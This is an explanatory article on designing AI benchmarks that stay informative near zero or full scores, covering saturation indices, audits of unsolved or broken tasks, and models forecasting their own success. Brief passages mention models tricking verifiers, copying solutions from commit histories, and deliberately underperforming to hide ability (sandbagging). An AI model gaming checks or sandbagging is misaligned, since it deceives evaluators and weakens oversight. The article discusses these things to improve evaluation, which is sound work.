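# Designing AI evaluations that still give information when every model fails or every model passes

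## How a benchmark stops telling models apart

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's performance on them. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, customers use them to compare products, and companies and governments use them to help decide how much caution a new system needs. A task may be an exam question, a faulty program to repair or a game to win. An attempt is one try at one task, from the first prompt to the final answer. A verifier, which may be a test program, a written rubric or a judge, determines whether the attempt passes. The pass rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, that a model passes, and most headline scores are pass rates.

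Two models' pass rates can differ only because of tasks that one model passes and the other fails. As models improve, an old benchmark comes to consist mostly of tasks that every model passes, while a new, harder one often starts with mostly tasks that no model passes. In both cases, scores are close together at the capability frontier, the limit of what the best current models can do. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models, usually because most of them pass most tasks.

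The bottom of the scale has received less attention than the top, though it matters at least as much for safety. Evaluators who test for a dangerous skill, such as breaking into a computer network, hope for a score of zero, but a model can score zero whether it is far from having the skill or one release away. The amount of information lost this way can be calculated, and several newer evaluation designs try to recover it, for instance by crediting intermediate steps or asking models to forecast their own success.

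### The information in one task

Item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for scoring exams, places test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale. In its simplest version, which carries the name of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, a model of ability θ passes a task of difficulty b with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing is one half. Each extra unit of ability, called a logit, multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7. Plotted against ability, the chance of passing forms an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. On the flat parts, a large change in ability hardly changes the chance of passing, so a pass or a fail there gives little information about the model's ability.

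Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for the Rasch curve is p(1 − p) per task. Information adds up across tasks, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred tasks that a model has a 50% chance of passing give 25 units of information and a standard error of about 0.2 logits. If the chance of passing each task is 1%, they give about one unit, and the standard error rises to about one logit.

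| Chance of passing | Information per task | Tasks that match 100 tasks at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | about 280 |
| 1% or 99% | about 0.01 | about 2,500 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | about 0.001 | about 25,000 |

Real benchmarks fit the Rasch curve only loosely, because the curve assumes that models differ in a single ability and that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. It is still the natural starting point, and the evaluator METR bases its time horizons on a similar curve that measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans.

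### What a score of zero rules out

A model with a 0.1% chance of passing each task has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of failing all 100 tasks in a benchmark that allows one attempt at each. A model ten times better, with a 1% chance per task, still scores zero about 37% of the time. Both models score zero in about a third of comparisons, and the better model comes out ahead in only about 60%. Yet their abilities differ by about 2.3 logits, enough to produce pass rates of roughly 24% and 76% on tasks whose difficulty is midway between the two models' abilities.

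A score of zero still puts an upper limit on a model's plausible pass rate. If the true chance of passing is p, the probability of n straight failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a bound that statisticians call the rule of three. Zero passes in 100 attempts therefore put the pass rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Both models in the example fall within that range, as would a model thirty times better than the weaker one. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a pass. The same rule applies to perfect scores, so after 100 passes in 100 attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

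More attempts are the obvious remedy, and they work in the example. With ten attempts at each task, the stronger model almost never scores zero, while the weaker one still does 37% of the time. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists costs between about $17,000 and $50,000 for a single run of one model through a set of puzzle games. Repeated attempts at one task are also rarely independent. A model that lacks the one idea a task requires may fail a thousand times for the same reason, and those failures carry little information about the next task.

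When pass rates are near zero, the verifier's mistakes also distort the comparison. If it wrongly accepts 1% of bad solutions, the measured pass rates of the two models in the example are about 1.1% and 2.0%, so a tenfold difference shrinks to less than twofold.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out the rule behind an unfamiliar visual puzzle. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet and colleagues (2025) listed seven systems that scored between 17% and 56% on the first version and between 0.9% and 3.0% on the harder second version. They generally do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful, because a few passes at that level probably come from crude heuristics or accidental pattern matches. The 5% threshold is a judgement from experience, but the systems' rankings support it. Icecuber, a program-search system from a 2020 competition, ranked below OpenAI's o1-pro and Anthropic's Claude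 3.7 on the first version and above both on the second.

### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, assembled 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly from the reports that major developers publish with their models. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and also score close to the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. When only the first condition holds, they call this stagnation.

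The saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth best models with the statistical error in that gap. Each model's score s has a standard error of the square root of s(1 − s)/m, where m stands for the size of the test. The two models' errors are combined to give the standard error of the gap. R is the gap divided by this combined error, and the index is e^(−R²). The index equals 1 when there is no gap and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. That one-point gap has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which gives an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, a gap of 11.4 points gives an index of 0.22.

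Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached an index of 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9. That share of nearly half depends on their choice to set m to the square root of the number of tasks, which keeps a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. For MATH-500, setting m to the full 500 tasks lowers the standard error to about 0.7 points and the index to about 0.14, which is in their "low" band. In their sensitivity check, switching to the full test size largely preserved the ranking of benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92) but left only 18% of them in the same band.

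Akhtar and colleagues also tested which properties go with saturation:

- **Age.** The saturated share rose from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five. That trend alone was not statistically significant, but age was among the most consistent predictors in a joint regression.
- **Test size.** Larger tests had lower indices. Part of this is built into the formula, since a larger test has a smaller standard error and the same gap then counts for more.
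- **Private test data.** Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference. The sample held only four private benchmarks, so a moderate benefit could easily have escaped notice.
- **Templates.** Benchmarks that generate their questions from a fixed pattern did not differ significantly from the rest.
- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks by experts looked more durable than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The groups differed in age overall, however, which makes this the least secure of the positive findings.

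ARC-AGI is now a weaker example of durability than when Akhtar and colleagues named it among the expert-made benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 test in December 2026. The best scored 91.25%, compared with a winning score of 24.03% the year before.

The index takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so its formula leaves out the second half of the definition, closeness to the top of the scale. This matters more for hard tests. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly refreshed questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. If all five models score zero, the gap and its standard error are both zero, so R is zero divided by zero. Akhtar and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator when the uncertainty is near zero. R then becomes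 0 and the index exactly 1, the same value that five perfect scores would produce. They warn that a cluster of low scores does not mean that models have solved the task, but a reader who has only the index cannot tell whether the scores are high or low.

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by rating 158 benchmarks separately on how widely scores spread and on how much room remains above them. Under its formulas, a benchmark on which every model scores zero gets the lowest rating for spread and the highest for room, while one on which every model is perfect gets the lowest rating for both. The two ratings can also differ between these extremes. Tau2-bench-Telecom, a test of customer-service agents, rates 0.90 for spread and 0.11 for room, so it still separates models but leaves little room for higher scores. The ratings correctly identify the problem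 with a benchmark, but they can't reveal a difference between two models that both score zero.

A gap between the best score and the maximum may also not be room for models to improve. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the saturation index by type of task and found that mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores, whereas most writing benchmarks levelled off well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes the shortfall to ambiguity that no model could resolve from the prompt. Faulty verifiers can produce the same plateau. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many often-failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, had checks that rejected working solutions. Evaluators therefore need to confirm that a task can be passed before they treat failure as a limit of the models.

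### ARC-AGI-3 between March and November 2026

Scores on the third ARC-AGI benchmark went from one end of the scale to the other within months. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play occasionally beats it, but the designers ran a million random moves to check that later levels can't be beaten by luck. They did this to avoid the kind of noise that made low scores on ARC-AGI-2 hard to interpret.

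The score measures how few actions a model needs compared with people, so a model that blunders through a level earns less than one that quickly grasps the rules. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by members of the public who completed it. People can solve every game, but in March 2026 the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

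Some of that failure came from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model tripled when the model kept its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories instead of losing them. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

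ARC Prize then added an adapted setup with these features. In September, it ran GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, in both setups. The table shows the model's scores by reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
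| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns cover the same games. In the standard setup, scores spread over 45 points and rise with effort, except for the anomalous result with no reasoning. In the adapted setup, they lie within about three points, and the highest effort does not produce the best score. Saturation therefore depends on both the benchmark and the setup. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapted setup, as Faisal notes, and 70.3% with the standard one, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

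So the adapted test stopped separating the best models within about six months of the benchmark's launch, while the standard test still has some room for higher scores. ARC Prize keeps both, using the standard test to compare models on equal terms and the adapted test to measure what a model can do with its developer's own features. The adapted score is more relevant for early warning of a capability, because users can switch on the same features. An evaluator who looked only at the standard scores in September would have thought GPT-6 Astra was far from mastering games it could already play almost perfectly. Its raw action counts still provided information beyond the adapted score. At maximum effort in the adapted setup, it needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

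### Forecasts and other process signals

Pass rates are outcome signals, which record whether an attempt succeeded. Process signals measure how a model works on a task, for example its plan, its decision to stop, or the probability of success it states beforehand. Two models that both score zero can differ in all of these.

Stated probabilities are the easiest to grade, and the two qualities that matter are calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted thing happens, so it passes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination, for a forecaster, means giving higher probabilities to the tasks it goes on to pass. A model that passes 30% of its tasks and predicts 30% for every one of them has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

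The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pass received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen fail. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

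When every attempt fails, AUROC is undefined because it needs at least one success and one failure. The Brier score can still be computed, and it equals the average of the squared forecasts. A model that forecast a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.81, and one that forecast 2% scores 0.0004. The Brier score can therefore separate two models with the same pass rate, but a model that predicts certain failure on any task, whatever its difficulty, gets a perfect 0. To find out whether a model can recognize which tasks it will fail, an evaluator has to include some that it can pass.

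## Terminal-Bench 3: what 125 unsolved tasks prove

An all-fail task is one that no evaluated model has legitimately passed. It may be too hard for the models, or it may be broken, with a missing file or a faulty verifier, and the pass rate is zero either way. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases for 125 all-fail tasks submitted to Terminal-Bench 3. In this benchmark, models work at the command line on jobs from software, science, security and other fields. Each task comes with an instruction, a computing environment, a verifier and a reference solution, which the task's author supplies to show that the task can be solved.

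The audit draws on the benchmark's production record of 1,081 pull requests (proposed changes to the benchmark), 639 scored tasks, 28,801 runs and $105,933 in logged spending on models. Most of the tasks were only candidates, and the first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0 contained 74 tasks, fewer than the 125 that no model passed. The audit therefore describes the supply of difficult tasks more than the finished benchmark.

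The record contains four kinds of run:

- 21,219 ordinary attempts, in which a model tries to do the task. Only a pass here counts as an honest pass.
- 1,605 runs of the reference solution, which the verifier should accept.
- 1,309 runs with an empty solution, which the verifier should reject.
- 4,668 runs in which the prompt told a model to pass by any available route, to find out what the verifier would accept.

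### The screen, step by step

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues checked each all-fail task against a list of rules in a fixed order and gave it the label of the first rule that fitted.

| Step | Rule | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reference solution fails | Broken reference | 14 |
| 2 | Infrastructure failures make up at least half of the ordinary failures | Infrastructure-limited | 8 |
| 3 | Strict evidence shows a way around the verifier | Passable only by bypass | 4 |
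| 4 | At least one reference run exists, and all of them pass | Certified-unsolved | 78 |
| 5 | No earlier rule fits | Uncertified | 21 |

So 78 of the 125 unsolved tasks, or 62%, survived. Of the other 47, 21 are uncertified. The published counts imply that none of these 21 has a passing reference run on record, so they may or may not work. The audit documents a fault in the remaining 26, about a fifth of the 125.

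The second rule is needed because a working reference solution does not guarantee that models got a fair attempt. The counts imply that six of the eight infrastructure-limited tasks had a passing reference run. The 50% threshold is a choice, but using nearby values changed the labels of only one to three tasks.

For the third rule, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues required a file or other lasting trace, found without relying on the score, that defeats the verifier's check at the moment of grading. Neither a suspicious gap in scores nor access to the verifier's files was enough. Four is therefore best read as a minimum. The empty-solution runs catch only the crudest verifier failure, because a verifier that rejects an empty answer may still accept a clever fake.

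The fourth rule has little evidence behind it for most tasks. Of the 78 certified tasks, 53 have only one recorded reference run, and one pass can't show that a task behaves the same way every time. Requiring at least two runs would leave 25 tasks. The other 53 would be excluded because the record contains no second run, not because they failed one.

Some of the evidence required judgement about what happened in an attempt. A panel of automatic judges was unanimous on 48 of 53 contested attempts, but its majority agreed with human labels on only 41, so the panel was more consistent than accurate. In a separate check designed to overturn 12 selected labels, none was overturned.

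### Two tasks that both score 0%

No model passed the task iron-codex in 33 attempts. Its reference solution passes, most of the failures were not caused by infrastructure, and the median failed attempt produced 275,373 tokens of output, so the models did a lot of work before they failed. No model passed the task pipeline-tied-weights either, but all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure failure before any substantive work began.

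By the rule of three, 33 failures at iron-codex would put the tested models' pass rate on that task below about 9%, if the attempts were independent. But the 18 failures at pipeline-tied-weights put no limit on the pass rate there, because no model really tried the task.

Low pass rates above zero are just as ambiguous. Among the 555 pull requests closed without acceptance, tasks rejected for unclear instructions had a mean pass rate of 17%, and those with broken or unpredictable setups averaged 18%. Tasks rejected as too hard or for having a verifier fitted too closely to one solution averaged 10%. Tasks with verifiers that a model could trick averaged 41%, which could be mistaken for moderate difficulty. The categories are approximate because a language model assigned the rejection reasons after reading the review threads once, but pass rates alone could not have replaced the review.

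### What "certified-unsolved" leaves open

The "unsolved" label means that the verifier accepted one solution, infrastructure problems did not dominate the results, there was no strict evidence of a bypass, and every evaluated model failed. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say this does not prove that a task is intrinsically hard.

A verifier may accept the task author's solution but reject other correct ones. This happened in Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the benchmark, even though people and models had reviewed its tasks before release. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in that version. On five of them, the pass rate rose from at most 15% to over 50% after repairs that centred on the verifier. Models had often been producing valid solutions that the old verifier did not recognize. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) reported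 that no task remained unsolved after all the repairs.

The repairs changed scores more than rankings. Across 19 combinations of model and scaffold, the rank correlation between the old and new versions was 0.958, while individual scores moved by up to 12 points. The two weakest combinations lost accuracy, which is consistent with 19 of the 28 repaired tasks being hard ones that weak models rarely solve. The zero scores caused by faulty tasks had mainly understated the stronger models' abilities.

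Time limits also make it harder to tell what a failure proves. In the repaired version, more than half of failed attempts ran out of time. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, a 20-point gap between two scaffolds running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 closed, so much of the apparent difference in skill was a difference in speed.

Models may also fail before reaching the part of a task its author meant to be difficult. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues describe attempts that consisted mostly of setup and getting software packages to work together. They leave such cases unresolved when the logs don't show what went wrong.

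Finally, the label applies to one set of models at one time. The best score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 at release was 34.4%. By late November 2026, the best on version 4.0 was 67.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. Better models account for only part of that rise, because the Terminal-Bench team had also removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and given every task an eight-hour limit.

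### Token cost as a measure of difficulty

Certification also doesn't rank the 78 tasks that remain, since they all have the same pass rate. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues tried to measure difficulty more finely by the number of output tokens a model needs. For each task with at least one honest pass, they took the successful attempt that used the fewest output tokens. After excluding tasks with broken references or suspect verifiers, they split the rest by pass rate and compared 217 harder tasks with 129 tractable ones.

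The fewest tokens used in any successful run of a task had a median of 24,829 for the harder tasks and 12,388 for the tractable ones. When a harder task was paired with a tractable one, the harder task had the higher minimum in about three-quarters of pairs (AUROC 0.750, 95% confidence interval 0.700 to 0.801).

Part of that difference may come from the method. A task that models rarely pass has fewer successes to take the minimum from, and the minimum of two values tends to be higher than the minimum of twenty from the same distribution. Token counts also vary with a model's verbosity and scaffold, and the models in the archive were not all tested under the same conditions.

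The measure can't be calculated for the all-fail tasks because they have no successful attempts. The cost of failed attempts is available, as it is for iron-codex, but a long failure can reflect either progress or unproductive repetition. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose an experiment that could be more informative, though they have not run it. They would keep the model, task and budget fixed and add prepared hints until the model passes. A task that needs one small hint may only have lacked context, while one that needs substantial guidance is more likely to be hard.

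### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Many Terminal-Bench 3 tasks went unsolved because they were new and hard. SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem when models passed most of its tasks, because whether there was still room to improve then depended on the few remaining failures. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, and three experts checked each one before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

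OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. These were persistent failures and not necessarily all-fail tasks. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the description did not mention. One test program imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.
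- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra functionality. One description mentioned a single bug, while its tests checked the repairs of three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that passed every other task would score about 84%, so a best score of 80.9% left very little room for real improvement.

The Terminal-Bench screen could also miss faults like these. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests and the human-written reference solution come from the same pull request, so the reference passes even the unreasonable tests. A check that runs only the reference would let the `get_annotation` task through. The 78 certified tasks could include similar cases, and someone would have to compare the tests with the instruction to find them.

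GPT-5.2 still solved 31 of the faulty tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not explicitly ask for, along with the software version that introduced it. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or exact wording for certain tasks, a sign that those tasks had appeared in its training data. Passing such a task is better evidence of memory than of skill. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

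OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The best models had reached 80.3%, more than the roughly 70% of tasks that are sound, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests may have accepted incomplete work, or the models may have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

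As models improve, broken tasks make up a larger share of their failures. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and models fail half of the sound ones, the impossible tasks account for about a tenth of all failures. If models fail only 5% of the sound tasks, that share rises to about half. Choosing tasks for their difficulty also raises the share of broken ones. For Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a collection of hard tasks drawn from many benchmarks, reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken.

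### Evidence to publish with a zero

Running the reference solution is an easy first check. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require online tools, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. Scoring each task's own reference run gave inconsistent results for 104 tasks. Those tasks were 4.3 times more likely to go unsolved by every model, and removing them raised every model's score by about six points without changing the ranking.

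Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend publishing several such checks alongside the pass rate. With additions that the other audits support, an evaluator who reads a zero as a limit of the models should publish:

- the results of repeated reference runs, and ideally of a second solution by someone who has not seen the first, since this can expose a verifier that accepts only one approach
- the result of a run with an empty solution, and of deliberate attempts to trick the verifier
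- the number of attempts, the models and scaffolds, the time and token limits, and the share of attempts that ended in a crash or timeout
- an expert's comparison of the verifier's demands with the instruction, including a search for correct work among the failed attempts
- the point at which attempts failed, and whether they reached the part that was meant to be hard
- a separate count of tasks whose status is still unknown.

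Saving each attempt's final output also helps, because evaluators who repair a verifier can then regrade old failures without rerunning the models. Open mathematical problems need a different standard, since they have no reference solution to run. A model that fails on purpose can still produce a misleading zero, even on a task that meets every condition on the list.

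## Asking models to forecast their own success

An audit can show that a task works and that every model really failed it, but the models still all score zero. Forecasts are one way to get more information from such a task. The model reads the task, estimates its probability of success and then attempts it. The evaluator compares the forecast with the verifier's result.

A forecast tests different things depending on when the model makes it. Before the attempt, it tests whether the model can judge its chances from the task alone. During the attempt, it tests whether the model can tell that its work is going wrong, and afterwards, whether it can recognize a bad solution. Two models that both fail can differ in any of these abilities, but it is harder to tell whether these differences indicate how close each model is to passing.

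### The scores when every attempt fails

By definition, when every attempt fails, AUROC is undefined and the Brier score is the mean of the squared forecasts. A model that always forecasts a 77% chance of success therefore scores 0.593, and one that always forecasts 20% scores 0.04. A script that prints "0%" without reading the tasks scores 0, the best possible score.

Another common measure, expected calibration error, groups similar forecasts and averages the gap between forecast and pass rate in each group. On all-fail tasks it equals the average forecast, so a script that always forecasts zero again gets the best score.

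The Brier score also penalizes variation in forecasts when a model fails every task. The score is then the mean of the squared forecasts, which equals the square of the mean forecast plus the variance. A model that forecasts 0% for half the tasks and 40% for the rest scores 0.08, twice as bad as the 0.04 it would get for forecasting 20% throughout, although the variation might have been informative if the model had been able to pass some tasks.

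The Brier score can rank two models in the wrong order even when both forecast honestly. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of passing each task, another has a 0.1% chance, and both forecast those chances correctly. If both fail every task, the model that was ten times more likely to pass gets the worse score, though the scores differ by only about 0.0001. On all-fail tasks, the Brier score therefore measures how overconfident a model is and doesn't reliably measure how close it is to success.

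### Overconfidence on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested forecasts on coding tasks that models sometimes pass. Their first experiment used the 1,140 short Python tasks in BigCodeBench. Each model forecast its chance of passing each task and attempted the task separately. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, so that a model couldn't solve the task while forecasting.

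Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested was overconfident, in that its average forecast was above its pass rate. Most discriminated better than chance between tasks they could and could not do. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Claude was the only family in which overconfidence fell and discrimination tended to rise with general capability, and most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

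In the second experiment, a model was offered nine contracts one after another, each for one coding task, and could accept or decline each. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1. Half the tasks were within the model's ability, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. All models kept forecasting success rates above 50%, even when shown their past failures. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 nevertheless raised their profits considerably, mostly by declining more contracts and only slightly by choosing better ones. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated forecasts, which is some evidence that the forecasts reflect whatever guides their behaviour.

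In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models got to know each task. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to pass, then slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail, so their discrimination rose and then dropped below its starting level. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

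Some of this overconfidence may come from the benchmark. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model that predicts success on one of these tasks and writes a valid fix will look overconfident if the fix fails the tests.

Forecasting skill also affects how well a model can fail on purpose. To hide its ability by scoring exactly 40% on a test, a model has to predict which questions it can answer. If it is overconfident, it will score below its target. Barkan and colleagues argue that with current models the shortfall would be significant and probably detectable. This safeguard would weaken if models became better at predicting their own success.

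Forecasts also adjust too little as tasks get harder. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on two sets of command-line tasks before taking any action. On the harder set, Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 15 percentage points and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 41. All models gave lower forecasts here than on the easier set, but their success rates dropped further, so overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 points. If that pattern continues on even harder tasks, models will forecast a fair amount of success on tasks that none of them can do.

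### A 77% forecast and a 22% success rate

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and a second agent, running on the same model, estimate the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run or change it. It gave forecasts before the attempt and after seeing the finished repair. In another variant, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the repair before giving its estimate.

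| Model | Success rate | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The "0%" script does surprisingly well even here, where a quarter to a third of attempts pass. Its Brier score equals the success rate, so it would get 0.35, 0.22 and 0.27 for the three models. Six of the nine sets of forecasts in the table score worse than the script. Gemini's best score, after the bug hunt, is 0.51.

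Broken tasks could explain part of the gap in this study too. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. If the sample had the same share, and Gemini had written valid fixes for all of those tasks but received no credit, its true success rate would be 52%, still 25 points below its forecast. The same extreme assumption would remove most of the gap for GPT and Claude.

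Looking for bugs lowered all three models' forecasts but didn't necessarily make them better informed. GPT's forecasts fell by about 11 points for good repairs and 12 for bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues got better calibration by applying a statistical correction to the ordinary forecasts. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points for bad repairs and 5 for good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, which suggests that the search found real faults. With only 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant. On a set of all-fail tasks, an evaluator could not have told whether the search had found real faults or had lowered forecasts regardless of the repair's quality, because any drop in the forecasts improves the Brier score.

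For all three models, forecasts made before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary forecasts made afterwards. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, and 0.64 before and 0.55 after for Claude. The confidence intervals overlap widely, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair can reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have considered how hard the task is.

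They also asked for forecasts partway through the work. GPT's and Claude's forecasts usually fell as the attempt went on, by about as much in attempts that passed as in those that failed. Barkan and colleagues instead saw confidence rise when Sonnet models judged their own work in progress. In both cases, the change was a weak predictor of the outcome.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models report their confidence at every step of long research questions. Confidence at the last step separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on word probabilities exceeded 0.60. One reason may be that models change course. On the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, 87% of attempts included at least one abandoned line of search, so an early forecast often concerned an approach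 the model later dropped. Forecasts are therefore a weak guide to [when a model should stop](#), at least on this kind of task.

### Difficulty that all models share

A model can predict many of its failures by recognizing tasks that look hard to everyone, so even forecasts with good discrimination may not draw on any information about that model in particular. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested for this with 20 models on six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific code. Before each question, the model gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether it could answer.

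On the factual and legal benchmarks, a single scale of difficulty explained most of the pattern of answers. The models broadly agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how easy a question had to be before they said yes. Moran and Whiting then compared pairs of models to see whether the more confident one did better on questions where their confidence differed. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one. On a general-knowledge version of the SQuAD benchmark, the average tau was 0.037, and the relationship disappeared when the two models had similar overall accuracy.

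Mathematics appeared to be an exception because many reasoning models solved the problem when asked whether they could. The relationship was strong only in pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model.

The forecasts were also least useful on the questions where models differ. Across all SQuAD questions, the shared confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale for actual performance. Without the questions on which nearly all models agreed, the correlation fell to 0.23. In six of seven comparisons, the share of models that answered yes predicted a given model's results better than 20 repeated answers from that model did. Yes-or-no answers can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance, so finer forecasts might contain information that this study missed.

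Ranking models by their forecasts has a serious problem when the models judge difficulty in the same way. Suppose two models base their forecasts on the same features of a task, but one consistently gives forecasts 10 percentage points lower. On tasks that both fail, the model with the lower forecasts gets the better Brier score, even if the other is closer to passing. If the evaluator corrects for this difference, the two sets of forecasts become identical and can't be used to rank the models.

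Models may not recognize which categories of task are hard for models in general. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked models that process images to predict their accuracy on tasks such as counting objects or reading charts. The open models' forecasts correctly identified the harder of two categories only 52% of the time, while predictions based on the other models' average accuracy were correct 94% of the time.

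Their results also show that overconfidence is no longer universal. Of 26 open models, 23 overestimated their accuracy, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated theirs by 12 and 18 points. An evaluator who routinely lowered forecasts would make the forecasts from these two models less accurate.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

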